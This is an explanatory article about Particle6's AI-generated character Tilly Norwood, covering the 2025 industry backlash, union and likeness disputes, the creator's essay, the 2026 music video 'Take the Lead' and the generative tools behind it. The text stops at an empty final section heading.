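# The AI Actress Tilly Norwood and the Music Video "Take the Lead"

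## The character and the reaction of 2025

On 10 March 2026, a few days before the Academy Awards, the London production company Particle6 released a song and music video called "Take the Lead". The singer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that the company promotes as an actress. In the song, Norwood responds to the film industry's hostility and urges human actors to adopt AI. Heise online reported that the lyrics describe AI as the key and not the enemy. Most critics and viewers disliked the release. TheWrap described the video as a surreal, tongue-in-cheek reply to a backlash. The backlash had started less than six months earlier, with a remark about talent agents at a film festival in Zurich.

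### Synthetic performers and digital replicas

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of existing material. A user describes a face or a scene in words, looks at the result, then changes the description and tries again. A company can use such tools to copy a real performer's face, body or voice, which the film industry calls a digital replica, or to make a screen character that copies nobody in particular, called a synthetic performer. The difference matters because a real performer can refuse to be copied or name a price, while a synthetic performer, at least in theory, involves nobody whose consent is needed or who must be paid.

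SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 screen actors and other performers, had made this distinction well before Norwood became known. In its one-page bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), the union explained that a synthetic performer must be wholly synthetic. A character voiced by a live performer does not qualify, and one that resembles an actual performer falls under the rules for replicas. The bulletin also covers cases in between, requiring a performer's consent if a company enters their name and a facial feature into a generative AI system and the output has recognizable eyes or a recognizable nose. The union added that it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers.

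Computer-made characters were nothing new, of course. But someone usually stood behind them. University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* contrasts Norwood with the familiar kind of computer-generated imagery, in which software transfers a performer's recorded movements to a digital figure, and with animation, where a human actor supplies the voice. (The 2026 video, which did use motion capture, makes that contrast less clean.)

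### How the company made the character

Eline van der Velden, who founded and runs Particle6, was an actor and comedian before she became an AI producer. She was born on Curaçao to a Dutch family, moved to Britain at 14 to study drama and musical theatre, and took a master's degree in physics at Imperial College London in 2008. Her best-known comic character was Miss Holland, a parody of beauty standards that she invented in 2012 and later played in a series for BBC Three.

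In February 2025 Van der Velden set up Xicoia, Particle6's AI division, which presents itself as a talent studio. It was set up to manage digital characters and make money from them, and Comics Beat reported that it planned more than 40. Van der Velden predicted that the next cultural icons would be synthetic stars "who never tire, never age". She explained the commercial idea most fully on stage at the Web Summit in Lisbon that November, in an interview published as The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*. She said ChatGPT's arrival three years earlier had convinced her that the industry would end up with AI talent, and she wanted Britain to export it. She called Norwood "an IP play", meaning intellectual property to build a world around, as Marvel does with its superheroes.

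The team wanted a British actress who looked real. Van der Velden says it went through about 2,000 photos before finding the right face, then began recreating her. About 15 people worked on the character. The team also looked for a name that nobody else had. When the actor Ryan Reynolds mocked Norwood in a phone company's advertisement, the closest match he could find was a Natalie "Tilly" Norwood. Van der Velden took this as proof that the search for a name had been thorough.

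CBS News has described the figure of 2,000 in different ways. *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI* refers to 2,000 "iterations", followed by acting tests in which the team tried out different emotions and van der Velden found the results not up to her standards "at all". In July 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* referred to 2,000 iterations of "the AI tool", which sounds like a long programme of software development. But van der Velden described the process to The Ankler as people looking through pictures. The number comes only from the company, and it gives some indication of how choosy the team was about a face, but not of whether the character can act.

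Michigan Public (2025), carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, noted that Norwood had so far only delivered monologues to the camera in social media clips, and that it was unclear whether the AI could play a scene with anybody else. Van der Velden compared the character to an onion and said the team had finished only the outside, with the personality still to come. When asked whether Norwood would be able to think and act on her own within a year, Van der Velden said yes.

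Norwood first appeared at the end of "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch of about two minutes that Particle6 released on 30 July 2025. The company made it with ten AI tools, and ChatGPT wrote the script. Hardly anyone noticed the sketch, and two months later TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency* reported that the character had just over 1,400 Instagram followers and a Facebook page with 16 friends.

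Some of the best-known reviews date from the end of September, when the Zurich announcement led critics to look up the sketch, and they were negative. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian acknowledged that it was technically competent but found it "relentlessly unfunny to watch", with teeth that kept blurring into a single white block. Joshua Wolens, in PC Gamer's *The AI industry's latest curse on humanity is a fake 'actress'*, complained of stilted voices and wrote that the skeleton seemed about to break out of the body with every wide movement of the mouth. William Hughes of The A.V. Club had a similar reaction and attributed it to the uncanny valley, the unease that an almost human figure can cause.

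Critics also objected to the way the company sold the character. One AI-generated clip on Norwood's Instagram account shows a development meeting in which a male executive is pleased that she will do anything he says. When The Ankler's interviewer raised the clip, Van der Velden answered that she comes from comedy and satire. Sophie Maddocks said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers* that the company was selling "a woman that cannot consent". The actress Jameela Jamil objected in November on similar grounds, calling it deeply disturbing to offer a teenage-looking girl who cannot refuse a sex scene.

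### The Zurich claim

On 27 September 2025 van der Velden spoke at the Zurich Summit, the industry event of the Zurich Film Festival. She said studios had changed their minds about AI. In February people in boardrooms had told her that it was not going to happen, and by May they wanted to do something with her company. According to PetaPixel's *Tilly Norwood is an AI Actress Seeking Hollywood Representation* (2025), she also told Diana Lodderhose of the trade publication Deadline that the company would soon announce which talent agency would represent Norwood. She did not name the agency, but the statement made Norwood famous.

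Deadline's headline, "Talent Agents Circle AI Actress Tilly Norwood", stated the agents' interest as fact, though the only evidence was the word of the person selling the character. Vulture, a culture site, criticized Deadline at the time for publishing the supposed interest without verifying it and setting off the news cycle that followed. Wolens was similarly unimpressed by the seller's claim that everyone was excited about the character. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* said the Zurich debut looked like little more than a publicity stunt. If so, it worked, as the Instagram account had 50,000 followers by 3 October.

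Actors took the claim at face value and directed their anger at the agencies. Melissa Barrera hoped that every actor represented by the agent who signed Norwood would leave. According to The Contrarian's *Split Screen*, Natasha Lyonne called on all the guilds to boycott any agency that signed Norwood. Lyonne does not oppose AI in film as such and had recently co-founded an AI production studio. Emily Blunt called the character "really, really scary" and begged agencies to stop. Mara Wilson, the former child star, believed that the company had composited the face from those of hundreds of living young women, and asked why it could not have hired one of them.

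The agencies that spoke publicly declined to represent Tilly Norwood. On 30 September, Leslie Siebert, president of Gersh, told Variety that the creation was frightening and that Gersh would not sign it, remarks also carried in The Express Tribune's *Gersh Agency President rejects representing AI Actress Tilly Norwood*. The leaders of WME, one of the three largest Hollywood agencies, also declined at a conference that day, according to TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025). "We represent humans," said the co-chairman Richard Weitz, who added that nobody had approached WME about the character. Neither agency quite promised never to sign an AI actor. Siebert expected the subject to keep coming up, and WME's president, Mark Shapiro, thought that an AI actor would arrive at some point but said WME was not in that business "right now".

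Nobody outside the company has confirmed that any agency held talks about signing Norwood, though confidential talks may well have taken place. An agent for several major stars told Variety that only one producer had mentioned her. In November van der Velden said that talks were still going on, but declined to say whether they involved any of the three big firms. She had still not named the interested agencies by April 2026, when Marie Claire's *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?* appeared. The idea of signing Norwood was less outlandish than the reaction suggested, because the agency CAA had signed Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, in 2020. Van der Velden said she had expected Norwood to go the same way.

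### The union's statement and the "paintbrush" reply

SAG-AFTRA also published its statement on 30 September. Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces the full text, which contains very different kinds of claims.

The union said that creativity should stay "human-centered" and that it opposed the replacement of human performers by synthetic ones. It called Norwood a character, not an actor, generated by a program whose makers had trained it on the work of countless performers without permission or payment. When The Ankler put this to Van der Velden, she agreed that the character was computer-generated and that the companies behind the AI models should license and pay for their training data. She disputed any suggestion that her team had modelled Norwood on particular people.

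The union also wrote that the character had no life experience to draw on and no emotion, and that audiences, "from what we've seen", were not interested in this sort of thing. That qualification was needed, because in September 2025 audiences had been offered only one short sketch and some social media clips of Norwood, which gave little evidence of their interest.

The union's economic objection was blunter, saying that Norwood solved no problem and created one, since producers could use "stolen performances" to put actors out of work. This was a fear about the future rather than a report of jobs lost, but it was plausible. Within a month the businessman Kevin O'Leary recommended that films replace their background actors with a hundred "Norwell Tillies", arguing that viewers would never know.

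Only the last point had legal force. The union reminded producers who had signed its contract that they could not use a synthetic performer without meeting their obligations, which "generally require notice and bargaining". Some news copies of the statement, including the one in Broadcast's *US actors union says it is ’opposed to the replacement of human* (2025), omitted "generally", which made the rule sound stricter than the union had claimed. Under the terms that the 2024 bulletin describes, a company had to tell the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration", a legal phrase that covers pay but can cover other things too. The union had no stated right to forbid the use of a synthetic performer. The contract was due for renewal in 2026, when the two sides would take up AI again.

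Sean Astin, the union's president, was milder in person. He told CBS News that Norwood could fairly be called an "avatar" or a "character", but not an "actress". He also said that van der Velden had every right to build creative things from legal, publicly available material. He objected to the technology companies that scrape the internet to train their systems. The British union Equity and the Canadian union ACTRA also condemned Norwood.

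Van der Velden had meanwhile posted a statement on Instagram to those who had "expressed anger" over the character. She wrote that Norwood was a creative work, not a substitute for a living person. She called AI "a new tool, a new paintbrush" and said it would no more displace live acting than animation, puppetry or computer-generated imagery had. Fortune (2025) reported that she hoped people would welcome AI into "the wider artistic family". She also turned off comments on the post.

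The comparison is partly fair, since puppets and cartoons did not end acting and a team of people did make choices in designing Norwood. But it fits poorly with how the company had promoted the character, which included looking for an agent to represent her. In July van der Velden had told the trade magazine Broadcast International that she wanted Norwood to be "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", and The A.V. Club set her reply beside her earlier claims. The comparison also overlooks the union's complaint, since a puppeteer does not need recordings of other people's performances to make a puppet.

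By November, Van der Velden had taken a more careful position. She wanted Norwood to be the Scarlett Johansson "of the AI genre", a third category alongside live action and animation, and to stay within it. She said that she had turned down offers for the character to appear in a film with real actors, and that if she were writing the rules, AI actors would not be allowed to take real actors' jobs. She expected human performers to enter the new genre through digital twins, her term for AI versions of real actors, which she said her company made only with the actors' explicit consent and for fair pay. This position is much easier to defend than the one from July. She maintains that it was the plan all along, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it was or whether she changed her position because of the criticism.

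### Complaints about likeness

Two women said that they recognized themselves in Norwood. Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actor, told The Scotsman that she believed the company had used an image of her face, and that Norwood's showreel copied her mannerisms in one scene. She told the reporter Jane Bradley that most pictures of Norwood did not look like her, but one promotional picture did. She identified it in STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'* as a medieval-themed image on the character's Instagram page. Equity approached the producer on her behalf and sought legal advice.

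Stella Hennen, a 20-year-old musician in Nashville, learned of Norwood from friends who kept sending her pictures. Her TikTok video calling Norwood her "doppleganger" drew almost 700,000 views, according to IBTimes UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double*. She had meant the video lightly, but she found the comments disturbing and contacted her manager and a lawyer.

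The company denied both claims in nearly identical words. It said it had developed Norwood from scratch, had not used either woman's likeness, and would never use a performer's likeness without consent and fair payment.

Resemblance is weak evidence that the character was copied from one actress, and it gets weaker as people name more lookalikes. Monroe and Hennen cannot both be the original, and some social media users saw the film star Florence Pugh. A conventionally pretty young face with brown hair will resemble many people. But the lookalikes do not refute Monroe's wider suspicion that the face draws on many actresses who never agreed to it. Equity complained that performers have no means of finding out. Even if the company truthfully said that it had typed in no one's name, Monroe would still not know whether pictures of her were in the software's training data.

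### Savings and secrecy agreements

Any interest Hollywood has in a synthetic performer is likely to be about money. Particle6 has claimed that using Norwood could cut production costs by 90 percent. Van der Velden told The Ankler that AI could halve the budget and schedule of a conventional film by supplying establishing shots, animals and the like, which would leave more time and money for the scenes with actors. She presented this as a way to rescue films that are 20 or 30 percent short of their budget, and so to get more actors into work.

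The two figures are easy to confuse, but the smaller saving keeps the human cast, while the larger one depends on a synthetic star. Neither figure was backed by accounts from an actual production. Jessica Karl of Bloomberg pointed out that AI footage is expensive to generate. Since van der Velden was also saying that Norwood would stay out of conventional films, it is unclear which productions were supposed to save 90 percent.

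In December, *AI actress Tilly Norwood ignites Hollywood debate on automation vs. authenticity* (Tsavkko Garcia, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that van der Velden had signed about 60 nondisclosure agreements for Norwood film projects, most of them in the range of $10 million to $50 million. The article's subheading calls these 60 signed "movie deals", but a nondisclosure agreement only commits the signers to keep a conversation confidential. People in film sign them before sharing a script or a budget, and signing one obliges nobody to finance, make or release anything. The sums were the sizes of the projects under discussion, not money that anyone had put up. The agreements do suggest that more people were willing to talk than the public refusals of September would lead one to expect, but the company ended 2025 without having announced a feature film for Norwood.

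## The January 2026 essay and the song based on it

In January 2026, van der Velden still had no film to show, but she made a fuller argument in an opinion essay for the trade paper Variety, urging actors to make and own AI characters themselves. "Take the Lead" makes the same argument in song. According to Particle6's press release, *AI SUPERSTAR TILLY NORWOOD DROPS DEBUT MUSICAL COMEDY VIDEO* (2026), a "recently published essay" by van der Velden inspired the song, as did an industry conversation about AI led by stars such as Matthew McConaughey and Ben Affleck.

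The company did not name the essay, but it appears to be the Variety piece. Van der Velden ended that piece by writing that AI actors were "not the enemy of acting" and were "its next evolution". Norwood sings both phrases, barely changed, in the last two lines of the chorus.

### What van der Velden proposed

Van der Velden claimed that AI is here to stay and that actors should prepare for it. She suggested that they create their own AI characters, which could be digital twins of themselves or invented people like Norwood. The actor would play the character through animation or performance capture, which records a person's movements and expressions and transfers them to a generated character. According to Vitrina's *Tilly Norwood Creator Doubles Down on AI ‘Actors’*, an automated summary of the essay, she considers ownership and consent the key ethical issue. The actor would own the character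 as intellectual property and control its use.

Van der Velden's most contentious claim was that this would be a "more ethical" way to perform. She was writing about working conditions, although Far Out's *Tilly Norwood creator claims AI actors are “more ethical” than humans* has a headline that makes this sound like a remark about moral character. She called it an "uncomfortable truth" that ordinary acting requires people to risk their bodies and sometimes their mental health. Actors also face constant scrutiny of their looks and age. She argued that an AI character would let them keep working without sacrificing their private lives or running into physical limits.

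She also argued that the artistry would stay human. She wrote that Andy Serkis, who played the computer-generated Gollum in The Lord of the Rings, "was acting, even though Gollum was digital", and said the same of Zoe Saldaña in Avatar. She added that a puppeteer has always been a performer and that "the soul of the performance still belongs to the human behind it".

The essay was unlikely to persuade the film industry. Far Out discussed it alongside a new campaign in which more than 700 film industry figures called AI companies' use of their work theft. One of them was Scarlett Johansson, and van der Velden had once wanted Norwood to be her successor.

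### The video and its lyrics

The video runs for four minutes and 16 seconds. It opens with a notice that "18 real humans" made it. Good Morning America's *AI-generated 'actress' appears in new music video addressing public backlash* (2026) reported that the notice also says no flamingos were harmed. Norwood then appears above London, backlit by a low sun, and sings to the camera. In the first verse she complains that people who talk about her miss "the human spark" behind the code. This is van der Velden's point that there is a real person and a creative vision behind the character.

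The video has little plot. Tangermann, in *The AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Just Dropped the Worst Music Video*, described it as a string of rise-to-fame clichés, and most of the scenes show Norwood being famous. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* (2026) mentions London rooftops, a bathtub and a limousine. Norwood also swings from a disco ball, appears on a talk show and signs autographs, according to Mouriquand (2026) in *Controversial AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood releases the worst song you've ever heard*. Paparazzi chase her, according to *Tilly Norwood AI Persona Releases Music Video Addressing Backlash*. A newspaper front page carries her picture under the headline "WHO NEEDS HER?"

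Some scenes refer to what she is made of. She struts between racks of computers, which Audacy's *What's Trending 03/11/26* (2026) called a "server farm runway". The flamingos that appear throughout the video carry hard drives as key rings. TechRadar's *Tilly Norwood's music video is so bad* mentions a giant plate of cookies that she casually throws away, probably a joke about website cookies. In another scene, she rides through a pink wall while singing about breaking down a wall.

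The key changes at the second chorus and Norwood walks on stage in a packed stadium, according to AIChief's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood's Song Crowned 'Worst Ever'*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch review. An AI choir sings with her. Elsewhere the video moves from London to the sky, with cities in the clouds, dolphins, an airliner marked "Tilly Air" and Norwood riding an inflatable flamingo. The company presented all this as a first glimpse of the Tillyverse, the fictional online world in which Norwood and other AI characters are to appear.

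In the chorus, Norwood repeats the essay's practical advice, telling actors to take the lead and "build your own". She promises that they will then be free and warns them not to fall behind. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Makes Debut in Music Video About Her Backlash* read this as a call on actors to create AI copies or characters, and found it a little menacing. The chorus doesn't specify what actors will be free from, but presumably it is injury, ageing and scrutiny. It also leaves out the consent and fair pay that make the essay's proposal more attractive to actors.

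It does, however, promise actors that they can "scale", a business term. An AI character can work on many productions at once, which benefits its owner but leaves fewer jobs for human actors.

Money comes up again in a line that Ubirata Online reproduced from The Hollywood Reporter, in which Norwood objects that people think she is just a "dollar dream". Dollar bills fall in the video, and Gizmodo's *AI-Generated ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood Drops a Music Video Ahead of the Oscars* reported that the symbols printed on them were unintelligible. The view that Norwood is just a "dollar dream" has some basis, since van der Velden had called the character "an IP play" four months earlier.

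### Digital twins for stars and for unknown actors

The proposal makes good sense for a star. McConaughey invested in the voice company ElevenLabs and worked with it on a digital twin of his voice, as TheWrap reported in an interview with van der Velden a few days after the video came out. People want that voice because they already know it, so he can charge for it and turn down uses he dislikes.

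Few producers are looking for an unknown actor's face in particular. A producer who needs an unfamiliar face can hire the actor, license the actor's digital twin, or generate a new character and pay no performer. Particle6 itself showed with Norwood that the third option exists. As such characters improve, an unknown actor's twin becomes less valuable, even if the actor owns it.

Van der Velden told TheWrap that actors could perform in pyjamas and without make-up, and AI tools would then put their digital twins, fully dressed and lit, into a medieval castle or a spaceship. She compared this to a rehearsal room, where actors can concentrate on the craft. It could help a good actor who cannot travel, provided that someone hires them, or a small production that cannot afford to film in a castle.

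She also imagined talented unknowns doing the motion capture for famous characters and becoming known for it, as the voice actresses and singers of Netflix's animated hit *KPop Demon Hunters* did. Some probably would, but a studio normally owns its famous characters, so these actors would work for a fee, much as actors do now, without the ownership that was the point of the essay.

Van der Velden is a test of her own proposal. In the press release, she called performance capture "a phenomenal way to bring an unknown actor like me closer to the craft". Unlike most unknown actors, she has a company that owns the character and gave her a crew. Even so, TheWrap remarked that few people in entertainment know her, though they may recognize Norwood. Sarah (2026) wrote in *Taffy Brodesser-Akner's interview with AI "actress" Tilly Norwood is absolutely haunting*, about the celebrity profiler's interview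 with the pair, that van der Velden would not accept that she had buried her own career behind Norwood's façade.

Van der Velden might not consider this a failure. She told TheWrap that she had wanted to use Norwood to play many different characters and to leave the public side of fame to the AI actress. An actor who hopes to become known still has reason to be wary of performing behind an invented face.

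The company's later publicity also suggests that demand would be for digital twins of actors who already have plenty of work. When asked whom she would like to work with, Norwood named Tom Holland and Olivia Colman, "but only if it were their digital twins", according to The News International's *AI actress Tilly Norwood eyes work with Tom Holland* (2026).

Amy Hume, writing for the University of Melbourne, warned that if audiences accept AI actors, entry-level and mid-level acting jobs could vanish. Those are the jobs in which actors build the reputations that would make their digital twins worth licensing. In *IBC ISSUE 2026* (2026), the trade magazine FEED's issue for a broadcasting convention that September, van der Velden again advised actors to prepare for motion capture and to license out their avatars. She admitted she could not promise that AI would leave the industry unchanged.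 The magazine remarked that having to resort to a digital twin "isn't exactly reassuring for performers", which seems right.

### The "more ethical" claim

The claim is easiest to accept when the work is dangerous, because a digital twin can fall off a building without the actor getting hurt. It is equally easy to accept when an illness or disability keeps an actor from certain parts.

It is harder to believe that AI characters would end the scrutiny of looks and age, because people scrutinized Norwood's looks closely. Film Stories' *The gates of hell have cracked open* observed that her makers seemed to have made her visibly older after complaints about an earlier video, and that her teeth were all exactly alike. Creative Bloq's *My final goodbye to AI ragebait* complained that her freckles moved. Van der Velden's own face escaped this scrutiny, so the arrangement gave the performer some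 protection, but it did so by hiding her. If an older actress can keep working only behind a young generated face, the industry still favors young faces.

Ageing may also be part of what audiences value. Los Angeles Times columnist Mary McNamara (2026) argued that actors' faults connect them to the rest of us, who also trip, say something dumb, fall ill and grow old. On this view, an AI character that spares actors these embarrassments also takes away a reason to watch them.

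As for mental health, van der Velden's own experience is discouraging. She told TheWrap that she had received death threats, which she called a "low point". She found it ironic that she was giving interviews about a character she had created partly to avoid giving them. Her case is unusual, since most actors with a digital twin would not be announcing a new kind of performer to a hostile industry, but the character did not stop angry people from contacting her.

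A lot also depends on who controls the character. Sophie Maddocks of the Annenberg School for Communication pointed out that Particle6 had advertised Norwood as "always ready to perform". Van der Velden treats an actor's physical limits as a burden that AI can lift, but a producer may see them as an expense, and a character without them as a bargain. An actor who owns a digital twin can still refuse to let it be used in a scene, but one who has signed away the rights cannot. An unknown actor who needs the money is in a weak position to insist on keeping those rights.

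An actor's consent to a digital twin also does not settle the union's complaint about training data. An actor may own her twin outright and still have built it with tools trained on other people's performances. The company policies described in the essay, including respect for copyright, apply to how Particle6 uses these tools but cannot control how other companies trained them. A tool whose maker has not paid for its training data does not meet van der Velden's own standard.

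### The comparison with Gollum

Serkis gave Gollum his movements, facial expressions and voice. Sanford (2024), in *Andy Serkis Thinks AI Is 'Magic'*, stressed how much of the character also came from programmers and designers. But Gollum was based throughout on one recognizable actor's performance, and the production hired artists and programmers to build the digital body around him.

In "Take the Lead", van der Velden supplied Norwood's movements and expressions. Generative tools produced the face, and the voice came from Suno, a commercial service that generates complete songs, including vocals. The comparison therefore fits Norwood's movements fairly well but fits her singing poorly, and singing is a large part of the performance in a music video.

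Van der Velden's comparison to Serkis in January was also premature. In the press release, Particle6 listed performance capture among the new techniques "only available this year". That implies that she had not acted out Norwood's movements in this way for the 2025 sketch and clips, which were what people had seen by January. The March video brought the character closer to the essay's description. TheWrap similarly called Norwood less of a wholly synthetic actor than before.

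Peter Jackson, the director of the Gollum films, partly agrees with van der Velden. In a masterclass at the Cannes Film Festival, he said that AI was "just a special effect" and that he saw no issue with using an actor's likeness with the actor's permission, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Van der Velden held up motion-capture actors such as Serkis as a model, but Jackson named AI's impact on them as a drawback.

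Her comparison with puppetry has a similar weakness. The Contrarian objected that puppetry, animation and computer-generated imagery all created jobs and needed teams of skilled people. Particle6 could reply that it employed 18 people on a four-minute video. That is a fair reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Norwood could cut production costs by 90 percent.

### Who is singing?

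Norwood calls herself "just a tool" in the first verse. Later she sings that she is "not a puppet" but the star, and near the end that she is "still human" and that her soul is in every move.

These lines make sense only if the singer keeps changing. If the "I" is the generated character, she may be a tool, but she is not human, and she is a puppet by the essay's own comparison, which makes the person behind the character the puppeteer. If the "I" is van der Velden performing through the character, she is human and not a puppet, and the line about the soul fits because the moves are hers. But then she is not a tool, and the voice singing that she is human is Suno's. A more generous listener could take "human" to mean "made by humans", which is roughly what viewers read in the opening notice, but that would make the line much less interesting.

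Van der Velden's defence of AI acting depends on keeping the performer and the tool separate, but the song conflates them. She had also conflated them in November, when she told The Ankler that Norwood would be able to think and act on her own within a year. Two months later, she wrote that the soul of the performance belonged to the human. If Norwood ever does act on her own, the comparison with a puppeteer will no longer apply.

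The song's audience is also unclear. "Build your own" is advice for human actors, since they are the ones without an AI character. But the last line addresses "AI Actors" and promises that "we create our fate". Gizmodo suggested that Norwood might be calling on other AI actors to rise up and replace humans, and the review that AIChief rewrote took the line as proof that she had been singing to fellow AI characters. The writers were more likely using "AI actors" as van der Velden had in her essay, to mean characters that human performers create and own. A listener who has not read the essay cannot know that, which makes the line an unfortunate slip in a song meant to reassure people who fear being replaced.

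### Comedy or plea

Van der Velden told ABC News after the release that people were taking Norwood "far too seriously" and that the character was "a bit of fun". Plenty of evidence supports her. The company billed the video as a musical comedy and employed a comedy writer. Its press release joked that not needing to breathe helps Norwood with a song that some might call "unsingable". Van der Velden had made her name with a parody, Miss Holland. Even Film Stories, which hated the song, thought it looked like a joking response to the anger of 2025.

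Other critics heard a sales pitch. Tangermann called the video the fever dream of an executive desperately trying to convince the public of AI's merits. TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff complained that Norwood sang her lines with "programmed sincerity".

The video makes fun of celebrity, with its private airline and adoring crowds, and of Norwood's vanity, but not of the idea that actors should adopt AI or fall behind. Van der Velden had argued for that idea seriously in Variety, and the chorus repeats it three times. The video uses comedy to get the idea a hearing. Her company described the purpose in much the same way on its project page, Creativepool's *Particle6 London*, where it wrote of using music, humour and spectacle to "reframe the debate" about AI performance. Calling the video a bit of fun accurately describes elements such as the flamingos, but it is also a convenient way to avoid defending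 the message of the chorus.

The video came out five days before the Oscars, which took place on 15 March, and the company's project page describes the timing as deliberate. On 22 January, the day of the nominations, Norwood's Instagram account had posted a picture of her at a podium holding an award. In the caption the company wrote for the video, she looked forward to the ceremony and asked about valet parking for her flamingo. The Express Tribune (2026) reported the caption as a planned appearance at the Academy Awards. Popverse found it tone-deaf to scold actors for not embracing AI in the week when the industry was celebrating their work.

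Oscars week was the best time to get attention, even though actors were perhaps least likely to be won over then. This lends some support to Creative Bloq's more cynical view that the video was ragebait, material designed to make people angry so that they will share it. Van der Velden has not admitted to that, but in FEED's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood* she said she was "really happy" for the character to have created the backlash, because it moved the conversation forward. The company's list of results on the project page begins with the press coverage and does not mention any actor who changed their mind.

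By September 2026 the company was offering another account. On her website, Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, the character introduces herself as "an awareness project" and "a warning light with a good haircut". She says the message has changed from what AI can do, in 2025, to what AI needs in 2026, namely rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. That message is reasonable, but it does not describe the song released in March 2026, where the chorus's only warning to actors is about being left behind.

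## How the song and the video were made

Particle6 said in its March press release that it generated the song "Take the Lead" with Suno and produced the video with "a suite of readily available AI tools" and its own "proprietary creative process". The company did not name the video tools or publish a budget or schedule, so outsiders have to infer the rest from its earlier work and from how such tools generally work.

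The best clue to which tools Particle6 used is the list of software behind the 2025 sketch, in Broadcast's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*. The team made still pictures of the characters with Google's Imagen 4 and varied the characters and settings with Runway and Flux. It turned text and stills into video clips with Google's Veo 3 and with Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. It cloned voices with ElevenLabs. Particle6 already knew these tools, so it probably used some of them, or their successors, seven months later. But new video models come out every few months, so it may also have used some that aren't on the list.

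The song probably came first, because a performer needs a finished track to mime to. The team would then have made pictures of Norwood in each setting, filmed van der Velden, generated the clips and cut them together. Particle6 has not confirmed this order.

### From lyrics to a finished track

A Suno user can type a one-line description and let Suno do the rest, or paste in finished lyrics and describe the style separately, for example as upbeat pop with a musical-theatre voice. Labels in the lyrics mark the verses and choruses. Suno then returns two complete versions of the song, with singing and instruments mixed. The user picks one, or changes the lyrics or the description and tries again.

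Particle6 has not disclosed who wrote the lyrics. The comedy writer on the crew is the most likely author, perhaps working from van der Velden's essay, which would explain why two of its phrases appear almost unchanged in the chorus. But the lyrics could also be AI-generated, since Suno can write lyrics and ChatGPT had written the script of the sketch. The company's list of jobs does not include a composer, singer or musician, so the melody and arrangement probably came from Suno, although someone on the team may have hummed a tune and uploaded the recording to Suno.

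Suno does not publish the details of its models, but it described them in general terms in an October 2026 court filing. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes the filing. Suno admitted that it built the models by showing a program millions of recordings, and that the program derived statistical insights from them.

Published research helps explain how statistics can turn into a song. OpenAI's Jukebox, a 2020 system, could already sing lyrics that a user supplied. It compresses recordings into long sequences of codes, each standing for a tiny fraction of a second of sound. A neural network learns to predict the next code from the previous codes, the lyrics and the musical style. To make a new song, the network predicts one code after another, much as a chatbot picks its next word, and a decoder turns the codes into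 sound. Other music generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until music remains. Suno may use either method or a mixture.

A system like Jukebox generates the voice and the band together, so nobody has to record either. This is why the voice needs no breath, as the press release joked. Human singers run out of air, so songwriters leave gaps and singers plan where to inhale. A network only has to produce plausible sound, so it can hold a phrase longer than any person could and start the next one immediately. It may well add breaths anyway, because the recordings it learned from contain them.

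The joke exaggerates the difference from an ordinary pop record, since studio engineers routinely assemble a vocal from several takes and cut out the breaths. The missing pauses for breath matter more to anyone who tries to sing the song live, and perhaps to van der Velden, whose movements Norwood follows.

### Performance capture without a suit

In TVBEurope's *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, Van der Velden described two ways of getting a performance out of Norwood. One appears to be ordinary prompting, where the team generates a clip and the acting may turn out badly. The other is performance capture, in which "I act, and she's overlaid". Her team mixes the two, so we cannot know which shots in the video follow her movements. The close-ups in which Norwood sings to the camera are the most likely to, since a shot of a distant figure on an inflatable flamingo has little need for an actor.

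This kind of capture needs only an ordinary camera. In each frame, software estimates the positions of the actor's joints and eyebrows, how wide her mouth is open and where she is looking. This produces a moving stick figure and a description of her changing expression, without her own looks. The team also supplies a picture of the character, and a video model generates new footage in which that character makes the actor's movements. Most such models start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, each guided by the picture and the movement data. Some tools can also replace the actor inside the original footage, which is closer to what van der Velden's word "overlaid" suggests.

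Several products could do this by early 2026. The American company Runway released Act-One, which transfers facial performances, in October 2024, and its successor Act-Two, which also transfers body and hand movements, in July 2025. Alibaba's Wan-Animate, which anyone can download, followed that September, and the Chinese video service Kling added a motion control feature in December. The production company Lambda Films lists Act-One among the accessible tools in its guide to AI video. Particle6 had used Runway's software for the sketch, so Runway is a natural guess, but there is no direct evidence that Particle6 used it here.

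Particle6's description of the technique as "only available this year" seems a little boastful, since such tools had been on sale for well over a year. Perhaps Particle6 used a new version, or the earlier ones had not been good enough for a singing close-up.

The filmmakers behind Gollum worked very differently. Andy Serkis wore a suit with markers, and cameras around the stage recorded their positions. Computers used those positions to move a digital skeleton inside a 3D model that artists had built. In the original trilogy, animators shaped Gollum's facial expressions by hand, using footage of Serkis as a reference.

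Gollum therefore existed as a computer model with fixed teeth, skin and proportions, which the artists could use in every shot. If an eyebrow looked wrong, an animator could move it without changing anything else. Generative video usually has no such model of the character. Norwood consists of reference pictures plus what the software has learned about how young women look and move. This spares a small company the suit, the special stage and months of modelling, but gives the team much less control over the result. Van der Velden told TVBEurope to "think Avatar", which is a fair description of her own part in the process but not of what happens after filming.

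### Why mouths, lettering and faces go wrong

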